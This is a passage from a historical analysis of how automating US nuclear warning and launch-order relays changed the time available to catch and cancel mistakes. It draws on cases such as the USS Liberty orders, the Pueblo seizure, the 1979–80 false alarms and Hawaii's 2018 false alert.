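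According to Air University's *The Minuteman III Legacy*, REACT "significantly shortened" both the launch timeline and retargeting. It is hard to say by how much, because the older accounts describe what the crews did but not how long it took.

| Step | Older practice | Present practice | Published times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the order | Voice networks and SAC's first data network | Automatic terminals; two people release each message | Under 3 minutes for the 1973 alert; now 1–2 minutes to format and send |
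| Collecting and sorting messages | Speaker, telephones and printers; an officer gathers the copies | A computer sorts messages and discards duplicates | No figure for either |
| Authenticating and preparing to launch | Two officers check codes by hand | Two officers check codes at one console | Now 1–2 minutes |
| Loading a new target | 25–40 minutes | A few minutes | As given |
| Launching | Two officers turn keys | Two officers turn keys | At the time in the order |

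Launch orders may now pass through one fewer human relay than they once did. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff Alerting Network* (LaFrance, 2003) describes the older Pentagon voice network, which ran to the senior commanders' headquarters. IEMATS also sent its messages there, and SAC had its own network to reach its crews. In Blair's account, the Pentagon now sends a launch order straight to the crews, while STRATCOM receives it at the same moment and mainly retransmits it.

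If SAC's headquarters relayed launch orders from the Pentagon to the crews, it was the best place in the chain to stop a mistake. Its officers had the sensor data on their own displays, so they could have known both that an order was genuine and that the warning behind it was false. But they had no instructions to judge a presidential order, and SAC's network may also have carried orders directly from Washington to the crews. It is therefore uncertain whether headquarters ever provided a real check. Blair thinks that STRATCOM could withhold an order today only if it had taken over the Pentagon center's duties.

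### What the crews can check

Authentication can expose an order that is forged, garbled, or sent by somebody without the right codes, but it cannot show whether the warning behind the order was accurate. Knight-Boyle writes that crews in their bunkers would have effectively no context for an order, including whether it was a response to an attack. She quotes Peter Feaver's testimony that the crews presume orders that come down the chain of command are legal.

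Launch crews cannot fully verify who gave an order. Blair points out that the command centers hold all the codes in a launch order and the president holds none. Matching codes therefore prove only that the message came from a center with access to them. The crews have to trust that the center meant to send the message and was relaying the president's decision.

It is not entirely clear how much of this checking a computer now does. According to Nuclear Companion, information appears on the REACT screens after it has been authenticated, sorted and cleared of duplicates, tasks crews once did by hand. But Knight-Boyle and Blair both describe officers comparing codes with those in a safe. Probably the computer rejects messages that do not decode properly, and the officers still check the launch codes themselves.

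Removing the duplicates took away only a limited safeguard. Officers who gathered several printed copies of an order could compare them, and a difference would have revealed a fault on one of the lines. But every copy came from the same command center, so if the center had sent the wrong order, all the copies would have agreed, much as every display in November 1979 showed the same simulated attack.

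The older methods also didn't give crews quiet time to think. SAC complained in 1987 that crews had too much to do. An officer who is collecting printouts from three racks and trying to read smudged letters has no attention to spare for the reasons behind the order. A clear message on a screen takes less time to read, but it probably makes it easier to notice that a message is malformed.

Each launch center still needs two people. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* says REACT is faster than older systems but does not let a single person launch a missile. Two of a squadron's five crews must also "vote" to launch. This rule protects well against one crew acting on its own but does little to stop an order that every crew receives.

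Suppose each crew has the same independent chance, r, of refusing a genuine order. The launch fails only if at least four of the five refuse, which has a probability of

5r⁴(1 − r) + r⁵

If each crew had a 10% chance of refusing, refusals would stop the launch about 0.05% of the time. Even if that chance were 50%, the missiles would still launch 81% of the time. Requiring two crews to agree protects much better against a crew's own mistakes. If each crew had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a malformed message, two or more would accept it only about 0.1% of the time. That figure assumes that the crews err independently, which they might not do if the message misled them all in the same way.

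Submarines may have one further check. According to Blair, a submarine that received a launch order without any earlier rise in alert would surface to confirm that the order was valid. A false alarm on an ordinary day would then be less likely to lead to a submarine launch, because the crew would have to contact someone who might by then know of the error. The check would help little in a crisis, when forces would already be on alert. Blair gives no source for the practice, and surfacing would expose a boat that relies on staying hidden.

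STRATCOM's official measure of success for this part of the chain is how likely the crews are to get a valid EAM and then do everything needed to commit a weapon, according to Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. A crew that questioned a valid order would lower this score, even if the president had given the order because of a false warning. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, argues that the designers built the system to enable the quick use of nuclear weapons, not to block it. Harvey, who is much more supportive of the present posture, also describes the Cold War system as optimized for rapid execution.

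### Calling an order back

To cancel a launch order, a command center would have to prepare and send a cancellation, probably by the same routes as the order, and the crews would have to authenticate it. The earlier numerical example left out the time these steps would take.

Suppose that a message takes d minutes to get from the president to the crews, who then need c minutes to launch. The missiles leave d + c minutes after he gives the order. If he cancels it x minutes after giving it, and the crews need a minutes to authenticate the cancellation, the crews will stop after x + d + a minutes. The cancellation works only if

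x < c − a

The transmission time, d, does not affect this margin, because a slow network delays the cancellation as much as the order. Faster transmission through SACDIN, IEMATS or DIRECT therefore did not reduce the margin unless a cancellation could have traveled by a quicker route, such as a direct telephone call. The margin depends only on the time that crews take after receiving the order, and REACT was the program that shortened it.

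The president now has very little time to cancel an ICBM launch order. If the crews need two minutes to launch and one to authenticate a cancellation, he must change his mind within a minute of giving the order. Blair writes that a termination message from STRATCOM would "almost certainly arrive too late" to stop an order. According to Nuclear Companion's history, the crews' launch panel has an "inhibit" command beside the launch command, but the history does not explain when crews could use it or whether it could interrupt a salvo that had started.

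Submarines offer more time. In Blair's 2019 timetable, their first missiles leave between minutes 35 and 40, whereas the incoming warheads should have landed by minute 30. If the warning was false, officials would know by then that nothing had exploded, at least five minutes before the first submarine launch. A cancellation that took three minutes to reach the boats could still arrive in time, though only just if the crews were quick. Harvey says that the communications links can carry messages to cease hostilities as well as orders to attack. Public accounts do not establish how reliably such a message would reach a submarine that was preparing to fire, and it would come too late to stop the ICBMs, which would already have launched.

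Bombers are different because their crews control the weapons until they release them. In peacetime the aircraft carry no nuclear weapons, and loading them takes 12 to 24 hours. Once armed, the bombers would need about eight hours to fly from the United States to the borders of their target countries, and commanders could recall them by two-way radio on the way. An error discovered an hour after launch would be found far too late to stop an ICBM, but a bomber would still have most of its flight ahead.

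A system built to send messages quickly may still be slow to retract them. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile. Knight-Boyle reports that the agency took 18 minutes to send a correction by email and 38 to send one by text message. Public alerts from a state agency are only loosely comparable to military orders, and military operators train much harder. But the false alert came from an authorized sender over the proper channel, as a mistaken launch order might, so recipients had no technical reason to reject it.

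### Orders sent by mistake

The best-known story of a crew catching a mistaken launch order comes from Okinawa during the Cuban missile crisis. Aaron Tovish published it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015, after hearing it from John Bordne, who served there with nuclear-armed cruise missiles. In Bordne's account, the crews received a launch order on October 28, 1962, and the codes matched. His captain noticed that American forces were not on the highest level of alert, though they should have been before a launch. Most of the crew's targets were also outside the Soviet Union. The captain telephoned for confirmation, and eventually an order came to stand down.

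If this happened, slack in the order relay prevented a disaster. In this account, authentication did not expose the error, and the captain caught it because he knew other facts and had time to telephone. But other veterans of the missile unit told the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that it never happened, and no released document is known to confirm it.

Blair writes in a footnote that he is "personally aware" of another mistake, in which STRATCOM retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. He does not give the date, say who noticed, or explain how far the message got. STRATCOM replaced SAC in 1992, so the error occurred when data networks already carried most of this traffic, unless Blair was using the newer name loosely.

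If the message contained only exercise codes, crews could have rejected it through ordinary authentication, and a faster network would have made no difference. A message with valid launch codes would have passed authentication. Two-person release, which DIRECT enforces, should make sending the wrong message less likely, but two people can still approve it if both believe it is the right one.

Every well-known case of a crew catching a mistaken order is disputed and rests on thin testimony. Secrecy may hide other cases. The military has more reason to publish an investigation when a false warning sets aircraft moving on public airfields than when a crew quietly rejects a bad message.

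### A smaller margin than in the warning relay

The November 1979 false alarm was corrected early enough that a president facing ICBMs would have had about 14 minutes to spare. The order relay has no comparable record of corrections, and for ICBMs it allows much less time. By Blair's figures, a president would have perhaps a minute to change his mind and still stop the first missiles.

Earlier crews may have had somewhat longer, since they collected and sorted their messages by hand. But they can't have taken very long if SAC hoped to launch before Soviet missiles arrived. Even several extra minutes would have helped only if someone outside the launch center had found the error and sent a cancellation, because the crews had no evidence about the warning.

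Automating the order relay has probably shortened the safety margin for ICBMs by a few minutes at most, and there is no undisputed case in which anyone used those minutes. A president can regain some or all of that time by deciding later. Submarines and bombers have much longer margins because their crews must prepare the boat to fire or fly the aircraft to its target, and faster message terminals do not shorten those steps.

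## Delays that made crises more dangerous

The relays that carry launch orders also carry orders to withdraw, corrections of mistakes and assurances between governments. A slow relay delays these too, and in several crises the late message would have made people safer.

### Letters in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev negotiated by letter. The historian Serhii Plokhy says in *Black Saturday*, a recorded JFK Library discussion, that translating, encoding, decoding and delivering a letter could take up to 24 hours. According to a collection of documents published by Macmillan, the delay was several hours and sometimes left leaders unsure which letter to answer.

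On October 26, Khrushchev sent a private letter offering to remove the missiles if the United States ended its blockade and promised not to invade Cuba. Hours after it arrived, on October 27, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter that added a condition. According to Plokhy, Khrushchev had used the radio to save time. Kennedy's advisers had two offers on different terms and no quick way to ask which one stood. Kennedy answered the first letter and released his reply to the press as he sent it.

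Military information was also late. *As Seen by the US*, a timeline of the crisis from JFK: The Last Speech, quotes Plokhy as saying that reports from Navy surveillance planes took hours to reach the White House. The president and his advisers were managing a blockade without knowing where the Soviet ships were at that moment.

None of these delays is known to have caused an attack, and the slow delivery of letters may have kept both leaders from replying in anger. But a leader who decided to back down could not tell the other for hours, while ships and aircraft kept moving.

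In June 1963, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up the hotline. It linked teletype machines by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The president would telephone a message to the Pentagon, where operators typed, encrypted and transmitted it. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) says a message could reach the Kremlin within minutes instead of hours. The hotline was faster, but it still relied on people to type and translate each message.

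### The orders that missed the Liberty

During the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, the American intelligence ship USS *Liberty* was off the Sinai coast. On June 7, the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided to move it farther from the fighting. The next day, before any of the orders to move had reached the ship, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked it and killed 34 of its crew.

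Congress investigated the messages twice. Staff of the House Appropriations Committee began studying the delays in August 1967, according to a National Security Agency (NSA) history. In 1971, an armed services subcommittee published an account of what happened to each message at each relay. NSA's *Remember the Liberty* reprints that account. The times below are in Greenwich Mean Time. The attack began at 12:10 on June 8.

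| Message | Released | Where it was late | When operators broadcast it to the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs to European Command: stay 20 nautical miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel | 22:41, June 7 | The Pentagon's communications station held it for over 14 hours, then sent the ship's copy to the Philippines | 21:35 |
| Joint Chiefs to European Command: stay 100 miles away | 01:10, June 8 | A clerk sent the ship's copy to the Philippines; later the Pentagon sent it to NSA, where staff filed it | No broadcast recorded |
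| European Command to the Navy's European headquarters, with a copy to the ship | 06:25 | A relay station in Germany lost one copy; the other spent nine hours passing through further stations | 16:46 |
| Navy's European headquarters to the Sixth Fleet | 04:55 | The Sixth Fleet received it at 05:18, but nobody told the *Liberty* | Not sent to the ship |
| Sixth Fleet to the *Liberty* | 09:17 | The fleet's flagship held it for over an hour, and a station in Asmara, now in Eritrea, sent it to Greece by mistake | 15:25 |

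Much of the delay occurred at headquarters rather than in transmission. At 23:50 on June 7, a representative of the Joint Chiefs telephoned the Navy's European headquarters and told the duty officer to order the ship 100 miles out. Staff there drafted the order but held it until written confirmation arrived. The Sixth Fleet acknowledged the order by teletype at 04:45 and took another four and a half hours to release its own message. It had a voice circuit to the ship but used the ordinary message system. By the time it released the message, nine and a half of the 12 hours and 20 minutes between the telephone call and the attack had passed.

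Waiting for written confirmation can stop a mistaken launch, and an officer who refused to fire a missile on a telephone order alone would be doing his job. Here, the same caution left a ship in danger. The people relaying messages also both caught and made mistakes. Staff in the Philippines noticed that the 100-mile order had the wrong routing code and sent it on within an hour, but clerks at the Pentagon then misread the corrected code.

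NSA's *Chronology Events* calls it "extremely unlikely" that the *Liberty* could have received the 100-mile order and acted on it in time. This is reasonable if every headquarters had to issue its own written order, but a direct call could have left enough time. If the ship was 12.5 miles from the coast, the closest her orders allowed her to go to Egypt, and could make 15 knots, she would have needed just under six hours to get 100 miles away. A call from the Sixth Fleet at 04:45 would have given her more than seven hours before the attack. If her orders had arrived instantly at 09:17, she would have had less than three hours and covered about 43 miles. Faster transmission alone would therefore not have given her time to complete the move, although even 43 miles might have been enough to avoid the attack.

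### The Pueblo and the crowded network

In January 1968, North Korea seized another American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*. Beiden (1970), in *Crisis Conferencing and the Pueblo Case*, traced the ship's calls for help using a House inquiry chaired by Otis Pike. The ship sent its first emergency message 20 minutes after a North Korean vessel threatened to open fire. A base in Japan relayed the second message, which said the North Koreans were preparing to board, before relaying the first. The first message reached the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* 15 minutes too late for its aircraft to help, and didn't reach a Marine air group in Japan until the next day.

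These timings are less reliable than those for the *Liberty*. NSA's internal memo *Report of the House Special Subcommittee on the USS Pueblo* (1969) says the inquiry's chronologies misrepresented how long the emergency messages took to handle, but it does not give corrected times.

It is also less clear that faster messages would have made the *Pueblo* crisis safer. Armed American aircraft might have reached the ship in time, which could have prevented her capture or started a battle with North Korea. Moving the *Liberty* out to sea would have carried no comparable risk.

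Delays like these tend to grow in a crisis because everyone sends messages at once. When the order for the *Liberty* reached the message center on the Sixth Fleet's flagship, operators were already preparing eight messages of equal or higher urgency. In 1981, the Reuters reporter Hanson, in *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, described a draft report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative arm. The draft said that the Pentagon's worldwide command network failed during crises because traffic was then at its peak. Pentagon officials called the criticism exaggerated. If the draft was right, the network would have been slowest to deliver a correction during a crisis, when it was most urgent.

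### The Norwegian notice

Norway notified Russia weeks before launching a research rocket in January 1995. Nobody passed the notice on to the radar crews, and this failed relay helped cause the alarm that led President Yeltsin to open his nuclear briefcase. A faster link would have made no difference, because there had been weeks to pass the notice on.

If the crews had received the notice, they would have had an innocent explanation as soon as the rocket appeared. American officers had such an explanation in March 1980 because they already knew about the satellite test whose data reached their displays.

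The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching ballistic missiles. According to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), the arrangement continues between the United States and Russia, and similar ones exist between Russia and China and between India and Pakistan. The 1988 agreement did not cover a Norwegian research rocket. Even when an agreement applies, someone in the receiving country has to pass the notice to the people monitoring the early-warning screens.

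### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

The false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 shows how long a correction can take after people have found the error. Wiley (2018), a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, gave the commission a timeline of the alert in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

At 8:05 a.m., a supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recording over the phone. The recording included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "this is not a drill." The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing only the sentence, and sent a real alert at 8:07. The federal alert system distributed it automatically, as designed, according to PreventionWeb's *All-hazards preparedness improvement action plan and report*. By 8:09, the agency's director had told the governor that the alert was false.

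Finding the error had taken about two minutes. Sending a correction over the same system took another 36:

| Time | What the agency or governor did |
|---|---|
| 8:12 | The agency canceled further retransmission. This did not send an all clear to people who had already received the alert. |
| 8:13–8:26 | Staff contacted county agencies and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their telephone lines. |
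| 8:20 | The agency posted a correction on social media. |
| 8:24 | The governor shared it. He said he had not known his Twitter password. |
| 8:27 | Staff met to decide what category of message to use for a correction. |
| 8:30 | They reached a federal official on the second attempt and agreed on a category within 45 seconds. |
| 8:31 | An official logged in and created the correction. |
| 8:45 | The agency sent it. |

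The US military's Pacific Command already knew there was no missile, so the alert caused public fear rather than a military response. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the 38-minute delay.

The agency has since slowed alerts by requiring two officers to validate each one, and sped up corrections by preparing a template. A second officer would probably have stopped the mistake, because the others in the room had understood that the call was an exercise. The software had already made the first officer pause with the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" But the prompt was the same for tests and real alerts and did not show the alert's text again, so it gave the officer no new reason for doubt.

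### Planning for late orders

Leaders who expect their orders to arrive late may prepare for the delay in dangerous ways. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in January 1961 that a commander facing a substantial Soviet attack might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the White House. Under such instructions, a failure like the one that cut SAC's lines in November 1961 could leave the decision to an officer who knew less than the president.

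This authority was delegated partly because communications were slow and partly because planners feared that an attack would kill the president or destroy the network. A faster network would not remove either of those dangers.

A working communication line can let leaders keep a decision they would otherwise have to delegate. Beiden recounts that during the Cuban crisis, the defense secretary insisted on speaking directly to the captain of a destroyer about to intercept a Soviet-controlled ship. The captain could not have known how the negotiations stood. Without that line, he would have had to follow orders written earlier.

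Commanders can also compensate for late orders by keeping forces on higher alert, so that crews need less time once an order arrives. An opponent may see the alert and raise its own. Leaders may also decide earlier. In the earlier numerical example, one president waits as long as he can before ordering a launch, and his missiles must leave by minute 25. If sending and carrying out his order always takes three minutes, he can wait until minute 22, when 0.4% of false warnings are still uncorrected. If it usually takes three minutes but might take ten, he must decide by minute 15 to be sure the missiles leave in time, and 2.4% of false warnings are still uncorrected at that point.

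A leader who wants to launch in time has to allow for the longest delay he thinks possible. If he allows ten minutes for an order that takes only three, he gives up seven minutes he could have spent checking the warning. This is a strong argument against relying on unplanned delay.

### Speeding up only the reassurance

Delay before an irreversible act can leave time to find a mistake, but delay in delivering a correction, a reassurance or an order to stop uses up that time. If all messages travel through the same network, slowing it causes both kinds of delay, so leaders do not get longer to cancel an order.

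Command rules could let orders that reduce danger take effect quickly while keeping the delay for orders that nobody can undo. For example, a duty officer could obey a telephoned order to withdraw but wait for confirmation of an order to attack. The American military already ranked messages by urgency, but its ranking did not make this distinction. The rules would also have to guard against forged messages, since an enemy might fake a cancellation to stop a real response.

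Conference calls can sometimes save time without taking anyone out of the chain. In an experiment that Beiden describes, 12 people on a conference call solved a problem within minutes, while a group using separate calls needed two to three hours and about 120 calls. He preferred conferences to direct calls between the top and bottom of the chain because the officers in between, who might know something vital, can hear the exchange and speak up.

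Washington and Moscow tried to speed up only warnings and reassurances. In a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, they promised to use the hotline "in situations requiring prompt clarification," according to the Federation of American Scientists. The hotline was still fairly slow for a missile alarm. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) says a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes. Translating an incoming message had usually taken about ten minutes.

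A protocol signed in September 1976 let either government send a code word and number instead of a full message. Both sides already held the text for each code, so nobody had to write or translate it during an emergency.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident may have involved a nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | Our warning system has detected unidentified objects; please clarify |
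| ATOM 333 | We have detected interference with our warning system or its communications; please clarify |
| ATOM 444 | One of our missiles, without a nuclear weapon, has gone off course and has left or may leave our territory |
| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident and might misread your actions; please clarify |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred and you might misread our actions |

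A government that received any of the three requests for clarification had to urgently send the information it had. None of the codes could order an attack, so sending them faster did not reduce the time available to stop an attack. The Pentagon also kept a human check on its hotline messages. Before releasing one, the officer in charge of the command center had to confirm with the White House that the text was authentic and that the president had approved it.

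If translation took as long in Moscow as in Washington, an uncoded question and its reply would take 30 minutes, as long as an ICBM's flight, even if Soviet officials answered at once. Sending the question in code would cut this to about 20 minutes, but the reply would still need translating. The exchange would then take roughly all the decision time that Barrett and colleagues assume for a president facing ICBMs, and far more than the three minutes or so they assume for submarine missiles. A denial would also prove little, since a government that had launched an attack would deny it too.

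ATOM 444 was more promising because the government that had lost control of its missile could send the code without waiting for a question, and the other side could check the claim against its own radar. It is not publicly known whether either government ever sent any of the codes. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the protocol may have been entirely secret until 2013.

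## Whether anyone decided to remove the delay

The negotiators of the 1976 codes chose which messages to speed up. The engineers and officers who automated the American warning and order networks left much less public evidence of such a choice. The suspicion that they removed a safety margin without deciding to rests on three claims:

- The delay had served as a check, because it gave people a way to find errors.
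- A program removed the delay.
- The program's sponsors justified it by speed, reliability or cost, without weighing the loss of the check.

All three conditions must hold. If a delay never helped anyone find an error, removing it did not reduce safety. If officials considered the loss of the check and accepted it, they made a decision, even if a bad one.

Some delays clearly fail this test. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), Charles Bowsher, head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), told a House subcommittee that in the late 1970s a power failure at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex could shut down the warning system for five or six minutes, until a second power source came on. Nobody can check a warning while the system is down, so an uninterruptible power supply would remove this delay without removing a safeguard.

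The order relay fails the test because there is no undisputed case of a crew using the old delays to catch a mistaken order.

The automatic warning network of the 1970s is a closer example of a decision to remove the delay. A person reading out warnings at NORAD would have stopped the random numbers of June 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) gives the basic objective of NORAD's computer upgrade as greater and more reliable information processing, and mentions no study of what a human relay might have caught. But NORAD already had computers when it began planning the upgrade in 1966, so it is unclear how much voice relaying was left to remove.

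People also kept checking warnings after machines began sending them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the routine in 1985. Sensors sent launch data to NORAD automatically. Its command director contacted the sensor sites before telling the other posts whether the launch was a threat. But automatic distribution let another post act before hearing the director's assessment, as SAC did in June 1980.

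### The warning computers after 1980

The fullest public record concerns differences between the command posts' computers. NORAD's system had different hardware and software from the one used by SAC and the two Pentagon command centers. Bowsher testified that the two systems could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognized the problem in 1980, but about half the differences remained in 1985.

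GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) repeated the criticism, saying that if the systems disagreed during an attack, there might be "some momentary confusion" about its size. Neither the testimony nor the public audit discusses whether a disagreement might help officers notice an error. GAO did take false alarms seriously. Bowsher said that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions," and that false events were still occurring.

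There were other strong reasons to replace the computers. GAO found that the machines controlling NORAD's displays were so old that their manufacturer no longer supplied spare parts. NORAD made its own parts or took them from retired machines. Many software changes took 18 to 24 months, because the same processors handled missile warning, air defense and other work, and a change to one function could affect the rest.

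The program that would make the displays identical began at least partly because the terms of an earlier purchase required the Air Force to replace the other posts' computers. According to the Department of Defense's *Modernization of the WWMCCS Information System (WIS)* (1981), the Air Force had approved those computers in 1977 to handle data from new sensors. The General Services Administration, which controlled federal computer purchases, allowed them as a four-year stopgap, on condition that the Air Force then replace them through competitive bidding. It later extended the deadline to 1986.

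According to GAO's *Attack Warning* (1987), the program was by then meant to show "identical" information on missile warnings and nuclear detonations at all four posts, at an estimated cost of $266 million.

The same fact sheet has a clearer example of a safeguard removed to save money. NORAD was also replacing the equipment that relayed messages from its sensors. In the original design, missile warning, air defense and space defense had physically separate hardware and software. When the estimated cost rose from $230 million to about $350 million, the Air Force dropped the physical separation and relied on software to keep the three apart, which helped bring the estimate down to $243 million. The program manager considered this acceptable because the chosen computers would keep working if some components failed.

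His answer shows that someone did consider the safety of the change, but the public explanation covers only breakdowns, and the chip that failed in June 1980 had left the system running. With this change, the Air Force gave up separation rather than delay.

The Air Force Space Command also considered canceling a manual step planned for the new display system, in which staff would type messages combining missile, air, space and intelligence warnings. Another program was expected to do something similar automatically about six months later. A person composing such a message might have noticed that its parts did not fit together, but the manual method had not yet come into use in the new system, so there is no record of whether it would have caught anything.

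GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reported that no phase of the five modernization programs was operational after almost eight years. The Air Force had planned to finish in 1987 but now needed at least five more years and another $535 million. The old differences between the computers therefore lasted longer than planned, though nobody is known to have kept them for safety.

### What a shared picture hides

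Disagreement between displays helped officers recognize the false alarms of June 1980. A failed chip caused that disagreement, so the displays would have differed even if every post had run the same program. The false alarms therefore don't show that running the same program at every post is dangerous.

In November 1979, the same simulated attack appeared on displays at several command posts even though their computers differed, and direct sensor data showed that it was not real. Both cases suggest that separate routes for the data matter more than separate software.

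Running different software at different posts could still expose a mistake in one program's calculations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program misreads one harmless event in 100 as an attack. If every post runs that program, 10,000 harmless events will produce about 100 false alarms, and each will appear on every display. If two posts run different programs that have the same error rate but make mistakes independently, both will misread the same event about once. However, they will disagree about 198 times, and officers will have to resolve each disagreement.

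Real programs are less independent than this. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defense problem. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Different programs are therefore a weaker check than the example suggests, and they still produce disagreements that take time to sort out. During a real attack, SAC could lose its bombers in that time, so GAO had good reason to count confusion as a danger.

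Whether a shared picture weakens the warning system depends on how the posts come to share it. If computers at separate posts ran the same program on data they each received directly, they would share the program's mistakes, but a bad chip or a corrupted message at one post would still make its picture differ from the others. If one computer sent copies of its picture to every post, the posts would agree even when the picture was wrong, as in November 1979.

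The American system appears to have moved partway toward distributing copies of centrally processed data. In 1981, according to the Department of Defense, all four posts still processed the direct satellite and PAVE PAWS data on their own computers. The 1986 plan put the major processing systems at Cheyenne Mountain and SAC. By 1997, computers at Cheyenne Mountain and an alternate warning center combined satellite and radar data and reported to users worldwide, according to the National Security Space Road Map's *Command Center Processing and Display System Replacement (CCPDS-R)* (1997). These descriptions don't make clear whether the Pentagon could still compare the combined picture with data straight from a sensor.

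Another program was supposed to strengthen that comparison. GAO wrote in 1987 that the program would send warnings from each sensor site to the command centers over as many as five communication systems at once, along with a secure voice link. It would make distribution more automatic while also giving officers another way to ask a radar crew what it was seeing.

Later planners gave various reasons for wanting a common picture. *Subsystem Migration (PDS-M)*, a briefing slide about replacing 21 warning displays at 16 sites, lists lower cost, simpler logistics and support for a common operating picture. It does not mention error-checking, but one slide is weak evidence of what its sponsors considered. According to the U.S. Air Force's *NCMC*, part of its budget request for 2021, adding data from more sensors would resolve ambiguity and increase leaders' "decision space." More data can resolve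 ambiguity, but a display that left out conflicting readings would look just as clear.

The following table applies the test to these changes. The judgments rest on public documents only.

| Change | Did the old arrangement work as a check? | Did a program remove it? | Did sponsors weigh the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic distribution of warnings | A voice relay would have blocked the June 1980 error | Partly | No public sign of it |
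| Identical processing at the four posts | No known case | Partly by 1985; planned in full | No public sign of it |
| Shared hardware for missile, air and space messages | No known case | Yes, before anyone built it | They considered breakdowns |
| New consoles for launch crews | No undisputed case | Yes | No public sign of it |

None of the four clearly meets all three conditions. Automatic distribution of warnings comes closest, but the documents don't establish how much of that work a person had previously done.

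### Three theories of unplanned loss

Safety researchers have several explanations of how an organization can lose a safeguard that nobody meant to give up. They developed these explanations outside nuclear command, so the evidence for each one matters as much as how well it fits the nuclear case.

Snook, a US Army officer, studied an accident over northern Iraq in April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters and killed 26 people. He attributed it partly to "practical drift," in which what people do gradually departs from written procedure. Over nearly three years of patrols, for example, helicopters had begun entering the no-fly zone before the fighters had swept it, although the general rule was that the fighters went first. Such habits suited each unit's daily work and caused no trouble until the units met unexpectedly. Leveson, Allen and Storey,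 in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, analyzed the same accident as a failure of control at every level of the organization, giving the crews' habits a smaller role.

Officers cannot drift away from an unplanned delay in Snook's sense, because it is not a written procedure. But they can drift into a useful habit, such as telephoning a radar site before believing a screen. An engineer who automates only the written procedure may never learn of the call. A program's sponsors could overlook a check this way, but no public document shows it happening in the warning network.

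Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1997 that organizations move toward the limit of safe operation as managers look for cheaper ways to work and staff look for easier ones. Where there are several layers of protection, weakening one has no visible effect, so people may not know how close they are to the limit until they cross it. He drew on disasters such as the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes computer simulations that reproduce this behavior. Because the simulations were built from his account, they show that it is consistent but cannot independently confirm it.

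The Air Force's decision to drop separate communications hardware fits Rasmussen's account well. Costs rose, the Air Force removed a layer of separation, and the remaining protections made the change look acceptable. The example would be more persuasive if there were evidence that the change later let an error spread.

Both men developed their theories from accidents. Researchers are less likely to study organizations that weakened a safeguard but later restored it or never needed it. The theories are therefore better for describing how drift can lead to disaster than for estimating how often drift occurs.

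The "law of stretched systems" holds that organizations use new capacity to work harder or faster, so they end up with no more slack than before. David Woods, who studies how people work with machines, credits the idea to Lawrence Hirschhorn. Woods supported it with a study of the 1991 Gulf War by Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner, who found that commanders took equipment meant to ease operators' work and used it to demand more of them. The law is a generalization from experience, and nobody has established it as precisely as its name suggests.

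A growing workload similarly used up NORAD's computing capacity. In 1981, the Department of Defense expected to connect 50 to 75 new or upgraded circuits to Cheyenne Mountain within five years. The posts later needed interim upgrades just to keep up. If leaders treated time in the same way, they would expect a faster relay to produce a faster decision, and would not use the minutes saved for checking. However, the public record does not show a commander shortening a deadline because the computers had become faster.

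### Checks that officials kept or restored

Officials did notice after 1980 that automation had removed useful checks. The most direct repair, which GAO reported in May 1981, was a rule that NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning message. This put a person back between NORAD's computers and the other posts, less than a year after the faulty chip had shown why one was needed. Whatever NORAD's planners had thought about human relays before June 1980, somebody then decided that checking warnings was worth the delay.

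The Pentagon also paid $16 million for the separate test facility and hurried its approval. According to Hart and Goldwater, officials completed the approvals in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18.

Hart and Goldwater advised keeping assessment separate from response, which ruled out the neatest arrangement, giving both jobs to SAC. Their advice is further evidence against an unthinking pursuit of efficiency.

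Planners sometimes sought speed deliberately. Missiles launched from a nearby submarine might quickly destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts, so Hart and Goldwater put a "high premium" on making full use of the time before the first impact. Planners who bought a faster network for this reason had decided that delay was dangerous. They may have been right about an attack and still have overlooked how the same delay helped during a false alarm. A written request for speed proves that they considered delay dangerous, but not whether they considered its value in a false alarm.

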